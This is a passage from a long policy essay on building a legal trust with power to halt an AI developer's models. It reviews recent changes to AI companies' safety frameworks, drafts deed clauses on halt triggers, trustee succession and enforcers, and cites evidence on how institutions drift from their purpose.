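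On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional pause, mainly citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It also called fixed lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid".

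The 2026 version requires a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has not matched them. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against careless competitors, although the danger may be greatest then. Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in.

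The definition of "highly capable" has changed twice since February, when it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that "progress" meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if progress was constant or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic concedes in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes excluded readings under which a model would probably have crossed the threshold sooner. They may well be honest clarifications, but drift would look much the same. The July version was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

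Critics objected mainly to the loss of the pause. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

OpenAI's rule for the most dangerous models was unfinished from the start. The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development", but only until it has specified what safeguards a Critical model needs. The company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably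 dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the 2025 version better than its predecessor but "underspecified". It argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because it did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

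The rule came under pressure in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). It paused some of its internal work on the model (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face breach as a sign of growing risk. By then it was rewriting the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* and described stronger safeguards for its release.

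A partial pause before the classification did not breach the rule, and the written threshold may have helped to slow the work. But OpenAI could end any halt by writing the missing standard itself, and it was revising the framework just as it needed that standard. Both companies changed their conditions when models came close to meeting them. Commercial pressure would explain that timing, but so would honest learning, since people often discover that a test is badly designed only when they have to use it. The example trust avoids part of this problem because the developer cannot amend the deed, but this also makes the trust more likely to be left with a bad test.

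### A duty to halt or a discretion

If the deed gives the trustees a duty to order a halt when the test is met, they breach the trust by failing to do so. If it gives them a discretion, they may choose not to order one. Courts rarely interfere with a discretion that trustees have considered honestly and on relevant grounds, so captured trustees could defend inaction quite easily. A duty also helps loyal trustees, who can tell an angry developer that they had no choice. But it may force a halt that does more harm than good, and the developer can go to court to argue that the test was not met.

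Some evidence suggests that discretion can produce caution. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the decision as proactive and not a response to an incident. The policy had not clearly required the delay, although since April it had explicitly left Anthropic free to pause in other circumstances. But the company chose the length of the delay, and its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so the episode does not show how it would behave if a pause were very expensive.

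Amodei does not want to rely on discretion alone. He has suggested that a new law could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No outsider can enforce that condition, because it depends on what the company believes.

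A deed can combine a duty with discretion. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's safety committee may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The example trust can likewise impose a duty above a fixed threshold and leave the trustees discretion below it. The trustees could still avoid the duty by never making an estimate, so the deed must require estimates at regular intervals.

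### Deadlock, vacancies and missing information

Clause 1 does not cover what happens if the trustees cannot decide, so the models would keep running. Anyone who wants the models to run would gain from delay, and the developer would benefit from every vacancy. The opposite default, under which permission to operate lapses unless the trustees renew it, has the same drawback as monthly credentials. It would also let a trustee demand favours in return for a vote.

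The best default depends on why the trustees cannot reach a decision. If one of five trustees does not vote, the other four can split evenly. One solution is to let two trustees order a short suspension, which lapses unless a third agrees to extend it. That gives a worried minority time to gather evidence without giving it lasting control. If too few trustees remain in office to decide anything, existing models could keep running while new ones wait. Users would keep the service they rely on, and the developer would have a reason to want the vacancies filled.

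The default should be stricter when information is missing. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes set a default that the better-informed party dislikes, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. The developer knows far more about its models than the trustees do, so if it withholds test results, the model should stop until the trustees receive them. The trustees must ask only for information they need, or this default would give them a second, much wider power to halt the model.

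### The trigger clause

The settlor adds a third clause:

*3. (a) The purpose of this trust is to decide whether any of the developer's AI models is too dangerous to the public to run, and to halt it if it is. The trustees shall use their power under clause 1 only for this purpose.*

*(b) The trustees shall order the suspension of a model if they estimate that it has at least a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in the next twelve months. A disaster is an event that kills at least a million people or does at least $10 trillion of damage, at the prices of the year of this deed. In making the estimate, they shall ignore the cost of a suspension and the risks from other developers' models.*

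*(c) The trustees shall make this estimate before each model's release and every six months afterwards. They shall first obtain an estimate from an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, and shall record their own figure and their reasons.*

*(d) If the developer does not supply information that the trustees reasonably need for an estimate within 14 days of their request, they shall suspend the model until it does.*

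*(e) Decisions require the votes of three trustees, but any two may suspend a model for up to 30 days, once only on the same evidence.*

*(f) The trustees shall give the developer a standing order that suspends every unreleased model whenever there have been fewer than three trustees for 60 days.*

Paragraph (a) states the purpose that clause 2 lacked and sets the standard for dangers that paragraph (b) does not cover. If a model might kill thousands of people but not a million, the trustees may still halt it under clause 1, but they do not have to.

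Because the threshold is fixed, paragraph (b) will require the trustees to halt the models to avoid an expected loss of as little as $50 billion, even if halting them comes to cost $500 billion. It also makes the trustees ignore the possibility that a less careful rival will take the developer's place. A settlor might accept both drawbacks to prevent the trigger from rising with the company's value. Later trustees may find the result absurd, and they could avoid it more easily by reporting an estimate of 0.4% than by asking a court to change the deed.

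## Choosing successors, and how purpose is lost through turnover

Clause 3 defines when the trustees should halt a model, but it depends on them to estimate the danger honestly. The settlor can choose five honest people as the first trustees, but someone else will have to choose all their successors.

Charitable foundations offer some evidence of how institutions change after their founders die. In *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, Galle (2021) used American tax returns to track foundations before and after the death of their last living donor. Administrative costs rose by about 12% relative to grants as soon as that donor died, and the share of assets that the foundations spent each year fell by about 7%. Donors die at roughly random times, so the death itself probably caused these changes. Galle concludes that managers run a foundation for their own comfort and security when no donor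 is watching. Shutdown trustees handle little money, but they too can put their own comfort first by never giving an unpopular order.

### Ways of filling a seat

Most American charities have self-perpetuating boards, in which the sitting members choose new ones, and Anthropic chose the same method for its trust. Outsiders have no vote, so a developer or a government cannot directly install its own candidate. It can still befriend the trustees, or suggest names when they want someone who understands AI. The board can also drift from its original purpose without outside influence, because people tend to pick successors who agree with them. Once three of the five trustees have drifted, they will probably choose others who have drifted the same way.

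*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) surveyed 5,115 nonprofits. Boards that tried to recruit friends or acquaintances of existing members were less active in every role except fundraising. Boards were more active in most roles, including financial oversight, when the organisation's members elected at least one board member. These are only correlations, and an inactive board may recruit friends because nobody else wants to join. The answers also came from chief executives describing their own boards.

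Scholars disagree about how well such boards work. *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* (Dent, 2014) reports an expert consensus that nonprofit governance is "generally abysmal", with ill-informed directors whom the chief executive dominates. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2026), a study of hospitals, also finds nonprofit governance relatively weak. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) argues that a sincere purpose can replace shareholder control, because people who believe in it need less supervision and hold each other to it. It cites a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which a clear purpose correlated with better financial results. That evidence comes from organisations that make or sell something every day, whereas shutdown trustees may seldom have to act on their purpose.

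The settlor could instead let outside bodies appoint the trustees, such as a university, a scientific academy or a government minister. Whoever controls the appointing body then controls the seat. A developer could fund the university's research or lobby the minister, and the appointing body may itself drift. Public pension funds in the United States show how outside interests can influence a board. *Political Representation and Governance* (Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh, 2018) found that funds with more state officials on their boards made worse private equity investments, although the officials had relatively strong financial education. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a 10% increase in the proportion of politicians was associated with a 0.7% lower net return. The poor results were also associated with political contributions from the finance industry, even though many of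 the officials held their seats under decades-old statutes.

A constituency, such as AI researchers, the developer's staff or its users, could elect the trustees. The weak point is the choice of voters, because the developer employs many of the researchers and users mostly want the models to keep running. If few people vote, a small organised group can win every seat. Andonov and colleagues found that boards dominated by elected pension members also underperformed, though by less than boards dominated by state officials, and mainly because the elected members had less financial experience. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Road Less Traveled* still favours more democracy, because power on some boards is concentrated in the executive director and a few unelected members.

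Selection by lot means drawing names at random from a pool of eligible people. Nobody can promise or sell a seat in advance, so anyone trying to capture the trustees has to influence the pool, the person who runs the draw, or the trustees after they take office. If the developer influenced a tenth of the pool, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least three of the five seats. If it influenced 40% of the pool, its chance would be 32%. A strict test of expertise could easily give the developer that much influence, because so many experts work for AI companies. Without such a test, the draw may pick people who neither understand nor care about the purpose.

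A mixed panel divides the choice of successor between several bodies, so anyone trying to capture the office has to win over more than one of them. From 1268, Venice chose its head of state through alternating rounds of lots and votes, which made it hard for any family to rig the result. The main weakness of a mixed panel is deadlock. If every body must agree, a developer that controls one of them can veto every strong candidate and wait for the others to accept a weak one.

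### Terms, removal and pay

A trustee who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. The European Court of Human Rights provides unusually direct evidence of this. The court has one judge from each member state, who sits on cases involving that state. Judges could seek another term until 2010, when terms became non-renewable for all of them at once. Stiansen's *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* shows that the change made judges significantly less likely to favor the states that had nominated them. Molbæk-Steensig's *Judicial independence and impartiality* finds that judges on non-renewable terms also wrote more opinions criticising their nominating states and fewer defending them. These findings fit with Hermansen and Naurin's *Holding Judges To Account*, which argues that governments prefer to reappoint judges who can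 move the court's decisions in the direction they want.

A single term does not settle what a trustee does next. Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that governments can reward loyal judges with other posts. A Council of Europe committee report by Cilevičs recommends better pension arrangements and suitable employment for judges who leave the court. Shutdown trustees would need similar protection, since the developer could offer them a job worth far more than their pay.

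Short terms mean more replacements, and each new trustee may understand the purpose differently, but long terms give the developer more time to win a trustee over. Term limits alone may not make trustees more diligent, since Ostrower found almost no connection between term limits and how active a board was.

Staggered terms slow down a takeover. If five trustees serve ten years each and one leaves every two years, someone who gains control of appointments still needs at least four years after filling a first seat to reach a majority of three. Each newcomer also joins four experienced trustees. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison, 2002) reports a computer simulation in which an organisation's culture was more stable when earlier recruits influenced later ones. The same process would preserve a culture that had already drifted.

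Whoever can remove a trustee can influence every decision that trustee makes. The developer should therefore have no part in removals. A bare majority of trustees should not have this power either, because on a board of five, three captured trustees could expel the other two. A court is slower to act but harder to capture.

Vacancies can help someone trying to capture the board well before the standing order in clause 3(f) takes effect. A long halt always needs three votes, so the developer must control three trustees to block it when five are in office, but only one when three are. The seats may also be hard to fill. In Ostrower's survey, 70% of nonprofits had difficulty finding board members, and those with more difficulty had boards that were less active in every role. A public advertisement would widen the search. Consultants writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review report that open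 recruitment brought in new talent and more engaged members, but they had only 35 survey responses and had run many such searches themselves.

Trustees also need an income that the developer cannot cut off. The leaders surveyed in *Non Profit Organizations Should Prioritize Governance in Board Selection Decisions* (2022) said their boards favor people who can give money when they recruit and retain members. A shutdown trust that relied on donors would probably attract people who had become rich from AI. Paying trustees would make them less dependent on other sources of money, but it may not make them more diligent. Ostrower found that paid boards had better attendance but were no more active in financial oversight or planning.

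### How a purpose changes as people pass it on

Even honest trustees can lose a purpose while teaching it to one another. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a group norm survives turnover in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961). They put volunteers in a dark room with secret helpers who exaggerated how far a point of light seemed to move. The volunteers copied them. The experimenters then replaced the group's members one at a time. The exaggeration outlasted the last helper by several rounds, but it shrank until the estimates were normal again.

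Dallinger's *Transmitting functions* describes a later experiment in which each participant learned how two quantities were related and then took a test. The answers became the next participant's lesson, and over time the lesson turned into what people already tended to believe. If this applies to trustees, a body that recruits from the AI industry will gradually adopt the industry's view of what is dangerous, whatever its founder thought.

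People can also turn a reason into a rule. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, researchers wrote short texts about imaginary creatures. One text explained that purple berries were poisonous to creatures called Glerks. New norms emerged as four generations of participants passed the texts along. Trustees might similarly turn "we halted that model because it could design a virus" into "we halt models that discuss viruses".

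Participants in these chains learned mainly from the people before them. Trustees can reread the deed and have years to discuss it, so their understanding should change more slowly. But the experiments suggest that new trustees should learn the purpose from the settlor's words before they hear their colleagues' version.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Some simple arithmetic shows how small losses add up. The numbers here are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose that each new trustee keeps the founder's understanding with probability 0.95, and that a seat never regains it after losing it. The chance that one seat still has it after 20 replacements is

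0.95^20 ≈ 36%

With ten-year terms, 20 replacements take 200 years. If careful selection raised the probability to 0.99, the result would be 82%.

A majority of five seats is more likely than a single seat to keep the founder's understanding at first, but less likely after many replacements. After five replacements in each seat, each seat has a 77% chance of having kept it, and the chance that at least three of the five have kept it is 92%. After 20 replacements in each seat, the chance is 36% for a single seat and 25% for a majority. These figures assume that the seats change independently.

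They also assume that nobody can bring the trustees back to their purpose. To relax that assumption, treat the whole body as either faithful or unfaithful during each term. A faithful body leaves the purpose with probability d per term, and something brings an unfaithful body back with probability r, most likely a person who can take the trustees to court. If F is the chance that the body is faithful this term, the chance for the next term is

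F(1 − d) + (1 − F)r

In the long run this chance settles where it equals F, which gives

F = r / (r + d)

With d = 0.05 and r = 0.01, the body is faithful in 17% of terms. Raising r to 0.10 increases that to 67%.

| Chance of correction per term (d = 0.05) | Faithful after 3 terms | Faithful after 20 terms | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 36% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 87% | 68% | 67% |

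Better selection could produce the same long-run improvement only by cutting d from 0.05 to 0.005, because the result depends on the ratio of r to d. The body would then lose its purpose once in 200 terms instead of once in 20. Creating a reasonable means of correction where hardly any exists is probably easier than making selection almost perfect, so correction can matter more than careful selection.

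After three ten-year terms, correction has made almost no difference, because most bodies have not yet lost their purpose. The quality of the first few appointments matters more during that period. A value of 0.10 is also not very good, because an unfaithful body would stay unfaithful for ten terms on average, or a century.

The model leaves out several important factors. When trustees choose their own successors, one bad appointment can lead to others. Capture can happen suddenly and is most likely when a halt would cost the developer most, so a body that is faithful in 67% of terms may be faithful much less often when it matters. People may also disagree about what counts as faithful. Someone with the power to correct the trustees could mistake a sensible new reading for drift, or could be captured and push faithful trustees away from the original purpose. If the reform that raised r to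 0.10 also raised d to 0.10, the long-run share of faithful terms would be 50%.

### How often institutions lose their purpose

The best-known estimate of d comes from research on patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now to give it away decades or centuries later. One risk is value drift, where the people who eventually control the money don't share the donor's values. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the researcher Philip Trammell gives a "very tentative" rate of 0.5% a year for drift and expropriation combined, which implies that such institutions last about 200 years on average.

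Trammell got this number, without statistics, from what he calls a cursory look at foundations and other institutions from the past thousand years, mostly the past few hundred. He counted those that were meant to last and had fairly well-defined values, but left out family trusts, which had done badly. He also found it hard to tell what many founders had wanted. ScotsCare, for example, began centuries ago as a charity for poor Scots in London, but its founder may have cared about Scots in particular or just about an urgent problem of the time.

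With ten-year terms, a 5% loss per term is about 0.5% a year, which happens to match Trammell's estimate but does not confirm either number. Trammell suggests that listeners also try rates of 0.1% and 2%. Without correction, the chance that a purpose survives for a century is 90% at 0.1% a year, 61% at 0.5%, and 13% at 2%. A settlor cannot determine from existing data which rate is closest.

His example of medieval religious orders also applies to correcting a trust that has drifted from its purpose. Some orders began with vows of poverty and had palaces 200 years later. Reformers then founded stricter branches, but the original orders kept the money. Similarly, if dissatisfied people founded a new and more faithful shutdown trust, the old trustees would keep the right to halt the developer's models, so any correction has to change the existing trust.

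Historical failures are hard to count. Donors in the Islamic world created thousands of charitable endowments called waqfs, few of which survive. An online discussion, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, points out that these failures may have been correlated. If a government seizes a thousand endowments in one year, that is a single event, so even a very large number of closures can fit a low annual failure rate. Survival also does not prove that an institution kept its original purpose. Hwang and Lund cite figures showing that about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals close each year, against roughly 0.2% of nonprofit ones, but a hospital can stay open long after its purpose has changed.

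Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, faced this problem when it planned a long-term investment fund in 2020. Its starting idea for a legally fixed objective was "to provide maximum benefit to all sentient beings", whenever and wherever they live. It wanted wording to protect against drift but leave room for new moral ideas. But future managers could use wording this broad to defend almost any decision. SjirH writes in *Investing to Give* that the fund might pay out after five years or after 500.

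*The case for investing to give later* (2020) concludes that investing can plausibly still pay after allowing for drift and expropriation. That reasoning does not apply to shutdown authority. An investor who earns 5% a year and loses 0.5% to drift still gains on average, but a right to halt AI models earns no return to offset the cases in which trustees have abandoned its purpose.

### The succession clause

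The settlor combines several of these methods in a fourth clause:

*4. (a) Each trustee serves one term of ten years and may not serve again. The first five serve for two, four, six, eight and ten years. Anyone who replaces a trustee early serves the rest of that term.*

*(b) A panel of five shall fill each vacancy. The trustees choose two of its members, and three universities listed in this deed choose one each. If a university closes or declines, the other two shall name another. The panel shall advertise the seat and list at least six people who understand AI and support the purpose in clause 3(a). Each name needs four votes. The panel shall then draw the new trustee from the list by lot, in public.*

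*(c) If the panel has not filled a seat within 90 days, any trustee or panel member may ask the Court of Chancery to do so.*

*(d) Trustees and panel members may not work for an AI developer, take money from one or own shares in one, except through a diversified fund. This applies from three years before they take office until three years after they leave.*

*(e) Only the Court of Chancery may remove a trustee, and only for incapacity, a breach of this deed or an interest that paragraph (d) forbids.*

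*(f) The settlor gives the trustees a separate fund for pay, staff and evaluators. All trustees receive the same pay, whatever they decide, and half of it for three years after they leave.*

*(g) Before meeting the other trustees, each new trustee shall read the settlor's statement of reasons and write down how he or she would decide ten cases that the settlor has described. The trustees shall keep every set of answers and compare them every ten years.*

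A developer that controlled two panel members could keep good candidates off the list but could not add its own. Even with control of four, it could not be sure which candidate would be drawn unless it controlled the whole list. The fund is expensive. If each year the trust spent $2 million and could safely withdraw 3% of the fund, the settlor would have to provide about $67 million. Paragraph (d) also excludes many of the people who know most about the developer's models, which will make the seats harder to fill.

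Paragraph (g) gives the trust a rough measure of drift, because different generations of trustees answer the same questions. The ten cases will eventually look dated, and a change in the answers might reflect better knowledge rather than lost purpose. Trustees could also skip the comparison or ignore its results, and the deed does not yet appoint anyone who could take them to court for doing so.

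## Enforcers: who can make the trustees comply

The trustees of the example trust could skip an estimate or leave a dangerous model running, and clauses 1 to 4 give nobody a clear right to sue them for it. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so it needs an enforcer with that right. In the earlier replacement arithmetic, the enforcer is also the main source of r, the chance that something brings unfaithful trustees back to their purpose.

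Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe the people who guard the missions of AI companies as "agents without principals, answerable to nobody but themselves". They argue that these guardians may do too much as well as too little. An enforcer should therefore also be able to stop trustees who halt a model for reasons outside the founding purpose. But a developer will itself sue over an improper halt, so the enforcer is mainly needed when trustees fail to halt a model they should.

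### From appointment to removal

The deed normally names the first enforcer. In Jersey, anyone except a trustee can hold the office, including a company or someone living abroad, according to the law firm Bedell Cristin. In Guernsey, even the settlor can be the enforcer, according to a guide on Mondaq. That suits the early years, because nobody knows the purpose better than the settlor, but the settlor will eventually die. The Cayman Islands statute makes it an offence for a trustee to accept property without taking steps to ensure that the settlor understands who will be able to enforce the trust. The maximum penalty is five years in prison.

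An enforcer may have a right to sue without any duty to do so. Cayman law allows either arrangement. Unless the deed shows a different intention, the law presumes that the enforcer owes a fiduciary duty to act responsibly so that the trustees carry out the trust properly. Jersey and Guernsey impose a duty to enforce the purpose. Carey Olsen explains that in Guernsey this means monitoring the trustees and being ready to take them to court. A duty matters when a power may go unused for decades, because an enforcer with only a right to sue could ignore the trustees all that time without doing anything wrong.

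The island laws suit shutdown authority least well on access to information. Jersey lets an enforcer see the accounts, but the trustees may keep the reasons for their decisions secret. Guernsey also protects trustees' deliberations, so that they can speak frankly. In March 2026, its Committee for Economic Development proposed extending this protection to papers that enforcers hold. Guernsey's parliament approved the change in May, but Mourant's *Amendments to Guernsey's trusts law* reports that officials are still drafting the legislation. A Cayman enforcer has the same rights to information as a beneficiary of an ordinary trust. Those rights may not cover the trustees' reasons either, since the English Court of Appeal decided in *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1964) that beneficiaries usually cannot demand them.

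Financial accounts help an enforcer catch trustees who steal from an endowment, but they would not show why the trustees of a shutdown trust put the chance of disaster at 0.4% rather than 0.6%. The deed therefore has to give the enforcer the right to see the trustees' reasons as well, even though trustees may write more guardedly if they expect someone to read their notes.

An enforcer who finds a breach can go to court. In the Cayman Islands, the enforcer has a beneficiary's remedies against the trustees and also against third parties, which could include a developer that had paid the trustees to stay quiet. Compensation is of little use because the trust has lost no money. The enforcer would instead ask the court to replace the trustees, or to order them to make the missing estimate or reconsider a decision. Jersey gives enforcers three years to sue over a breach, so an enforcer who waits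 too long can lose the claim. This limit matters less for a shutdown trust, because each new failure to make an estimate is a new breach.

Cayman law makes the enforcer's right to sue almost exclusive. Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) describes *In re G Trust*, in which a judge provisionally suggested that some beneficiaries should argue against an application by the trustee. He changed his mind after further submissions, because under the statute only enforcers have standing to enforce a STAR trust. The statute still lets one trustee enforce another's duties. In the example trust, a loyal trustee outvoted by the other four would be the best-informed person to sue them, but would have to keep working with them.

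Trustees in Jersey and Guernsey are responsible for supervising their own enforcer. They must secure a replacement if the office falls vacant, and they must ask the court to remove the enforcer if they have reason to believe that person is unfit or refuses to act.

### Who watches the enforcer

Heape doubts that trustees will act against a failing enforcer, although every purpose trust regime he knew of in 2008 relied mainly on them to do so. He compares it to expecting a company to dismiss its auditor for not taking action against the company. Trustees who are breaking the terms of the trust have good reason to keep an enforcer who does not notice. In Guernsey, the settlor, a law officer and anyone with the court's permission could also complain about an enforcer, but only the trustee had a duty to.

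He also points out that the Jersey and Guernsey rules don't prevent an associate of the trustee from becoming the enforcer. The drafters apparently thought the enforcer's fiduciary duty was enough protection. A trustee's business partner could therefore become the enforcer and have a strict duty to sue the trustee, while only the trustee would have a duty to complain if the partner didn't sue.

Heape would borrow a rule from company auditing and have the law require trusts to change their enforcer after a fixed period, so that the enforcer can't grow close to the trustee. Since 2002 American law has made the lead audit partner of a public company step down after five years, but the firm can stay. The European Union is stricter and generally makes listed companies change the firm itself after ten years. Some knowledge is lost with each change, and rotation achieves little if the trustees choose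 the next enforcer, because they can appoint another friend.

An article on Mondaq attributes criticism of Cayman enforcers to a limited understanding of the role, saying the statute clearly gives only them the right to enforce a STAR trust. That doesn't answer Heape's doubt about whether enforcers will use this right. Cayman law partly addresses the problem by letting a second enforcer, or anyone the deed authorises, sue an enforcer who neglects the duty. A settlor can use this by appointing two enforcers through different bodies.

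### The A Trust

*In the matter of AA v JTC (Cayman) Limited* (2024), known as the A Trust case, is the first published judgment on how a court treats an enforcer's own decision. It was decided by the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands. The A Trust was a STAR purpose trust that held shares, and its deed required the trustee to exercise the rights attached to them as the enforcer instructed in writing. The enforcer decided on an instruction that was central to the trust's purpose. Because the step was "momentous", he asked the court to approve it before he acted.

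Mr Justice Kawaley held that an enforcer can ask for approval on the same basis as a trustee. He then applied four questions that courts already used for trustees:

1. Does the enforcer have the power to do this?
2. Has the enforcer genuinely concluded that it would further the trust's purposes?
3. Would a reasonable enforcer reach that conclusion?
4. Does the enforcer have a conflict of interest that prevents the court from approving?

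The judge was satisfied on all four. The enforcer had deliberated carefully, taken legal advice and disclosed what might look like conflicts.

In *STAR Trusts*, Brown calls the third question central and says it mainly concerns whether the decision was rational. The judge had to find only that a reasonable enforcer "could have reached the same decision", not that the instruction was the best one available. The deed had given the choice to the enforcer, and judges who approved only the decisions they would have made themselves would in effect hold that power, usually with less knowledge of the subject. Approval protects the decision-maker from later claims about the same matter, but Brown notes that this protection is lost without full and frank disclosure. Carey Olsen, which acted for the enforcer in the case, recommends the judgment in *Written the STARs* to enforcers who face hostility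 within a trust.

A rationality test makes it hard to win a case about a failure to halt. Suppose two groups of trustees study the same model, and one puts the chance of disaster at 0.3% and the other at 0.8%. A judge might find both estimates reasonable, although clause 3(b) requires a halt only on the second. An enforcer who argues only that 0.3% is too low will probably lose. The enforcer has a much stronger case if the trustees never obtained an outside estimate, departed from one without giving reasons, or were discussing jobs with the developer. Much of the trust's enforceability therefore depends on the procedural duties in clause 3(c).

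The enforcer of the A Trust supervised the trustee and also gave instructions that the trustee had to follow. If the example trust copied that arrangement, its enforcer would hold shutdown authority and the trustees would only pass on the orders. The settlor would then need a second enforcer to supervise the first.

### Public enforcers and the Hershey Trust

The attorney general usually enforces a charitable trust, but most American states assign very few people to this work. Lott, Boris and colleagues surveyed the responsible offices in 2013 and 2014 for *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff in 48 jurisdictions. In 31% of jurisdictions the work occupied less than one full-time post, and in just over half it occupied fewer than three. The offices were more likely to list fundraising abuses (62%) than the enforcement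 of trusts (36%) among their most common areas of work.

The United States has about 1.4 million charities, according to two retired state charity officials, Gano and Emerson (2025), in *Toward the Ideal of Uniformity, Transparency and Efficiency in State Regulation*. That is very roughly one regulator for every 3,900 charities. They write that 9% of states have ten or more staff, but Lott and colleagues found nine jurisdictions, or 19%, so Gano and Emerson may have mistaken the count for a percentage. More important for a shutdown trust, they explain that staff in small offices know how to process registrations but are not trained investigators. Their cases usually begin with a complaint, a required notice or a press report. If trustees quietly decide not to halt a model, there may be no complaint, notice or report.

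Attorneys general do act on prominent cases, as those of California and Delaware did over OpenAI's restructuring, but they may have motives other than enforcing the trust. The best-known example is the Hershey dispute of 2002. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, had given most of his fortune to a trust for a school for orphans. The trust controlled about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and its trustees proposed to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single investment. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and their town. The state's Attorney General, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor in the November election, asked a county court to stop the sale and obtained an injunction in September. The trustees gave up the plan, although Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion.

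Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff argue in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that the intervention harmed the children Fisher was supposed to protect. After adjusting for market movements, they found that Hershey's shares rose more than 25% on news of the sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They put the cost to the school's trust at roughly $850 million. This supports the view that Fisher acted for local voters, who cared more about keeping the company than about making the school richer.

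But share prices do not measure everything the founder cared about. Milton Hershey built the town as well as the school, and he might have objected to a sale at any price. An ambitious politician can also be right about a founder's wishes. The case began as enforcement of the trustees' existing duties, but Pennsylvania's legislature then changed those duties for any trustees in this position by requiring them to consider how a sale would affect the community.

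Similar pressure on a shutdown trust would mostly favour the developer, because its employees and customers vote. An attorney general hoping to become governor would gain more from blocking a halt than from demanding one, at least until a disaster happened.

### Donors, heirs and others

Donors care how their gifts are used, but American courts have traditionally not let them sue to enforce the terms. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation sued the University of Bridgeport for putting nursing scholarship money into its general funds, and in 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation had no standing. But in 2001 New York's courts let the widow of Brinkley Smithers sue a hospital over his gift for treating alcoholism. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted, lets the person who created a charitable trust sue to enforce it. Some donors' families have litigated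 for years, as the Robertsons did against Princeton University.

Some recent state laws extend this right to endowments. Kansas's Donor Intent Protection Act, passed in 2023, lets a donor sue a charity for breaking a written endowment agreement. The donor's legal representative, who may be someone named in the agreement for that purpose, can also sue. The court can order the charity to comply but not to return the money to the donor, which removes one bad motive for suing. These laws do not cover a non-charitable trust that holds contractual promises, but a named representative has nearly the same role as an enforcer.

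Heirs are a riskier choice because they did not choose the purpose and could profit if the trust failed. A settlor who wants a relative as enforcer should exclude anyone who would gain from the trust's failure.

Courts sometimes let people sue over a charity if they have a special interest in it, meaning a stake that the general public does not share. The test can be strict. In 2006 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the alumni association of Hershey's school had no standing to challenge an agreement between the trustees and the Attorney General, even though its members knew the school well. The test is even less suited to the danger from an AI model, which threatens almost everyone and so gives nobody a special interest.

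An AI regulator would understand the evidence better than an attorney general's charity staff. But a regulator that can halt a model itself has little reason to sue trustees for failing to do so. One without that power may depend on the developer for information. Courts can also supervise a trust directly, and Cayman trustees who have no enforcer can ask the court to do this. The example deed could require its trustees to report to a judge every year, but if the judge hears only from the trustees, no one will point out what they left out.

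### What an enforcer of shutdown authority needs

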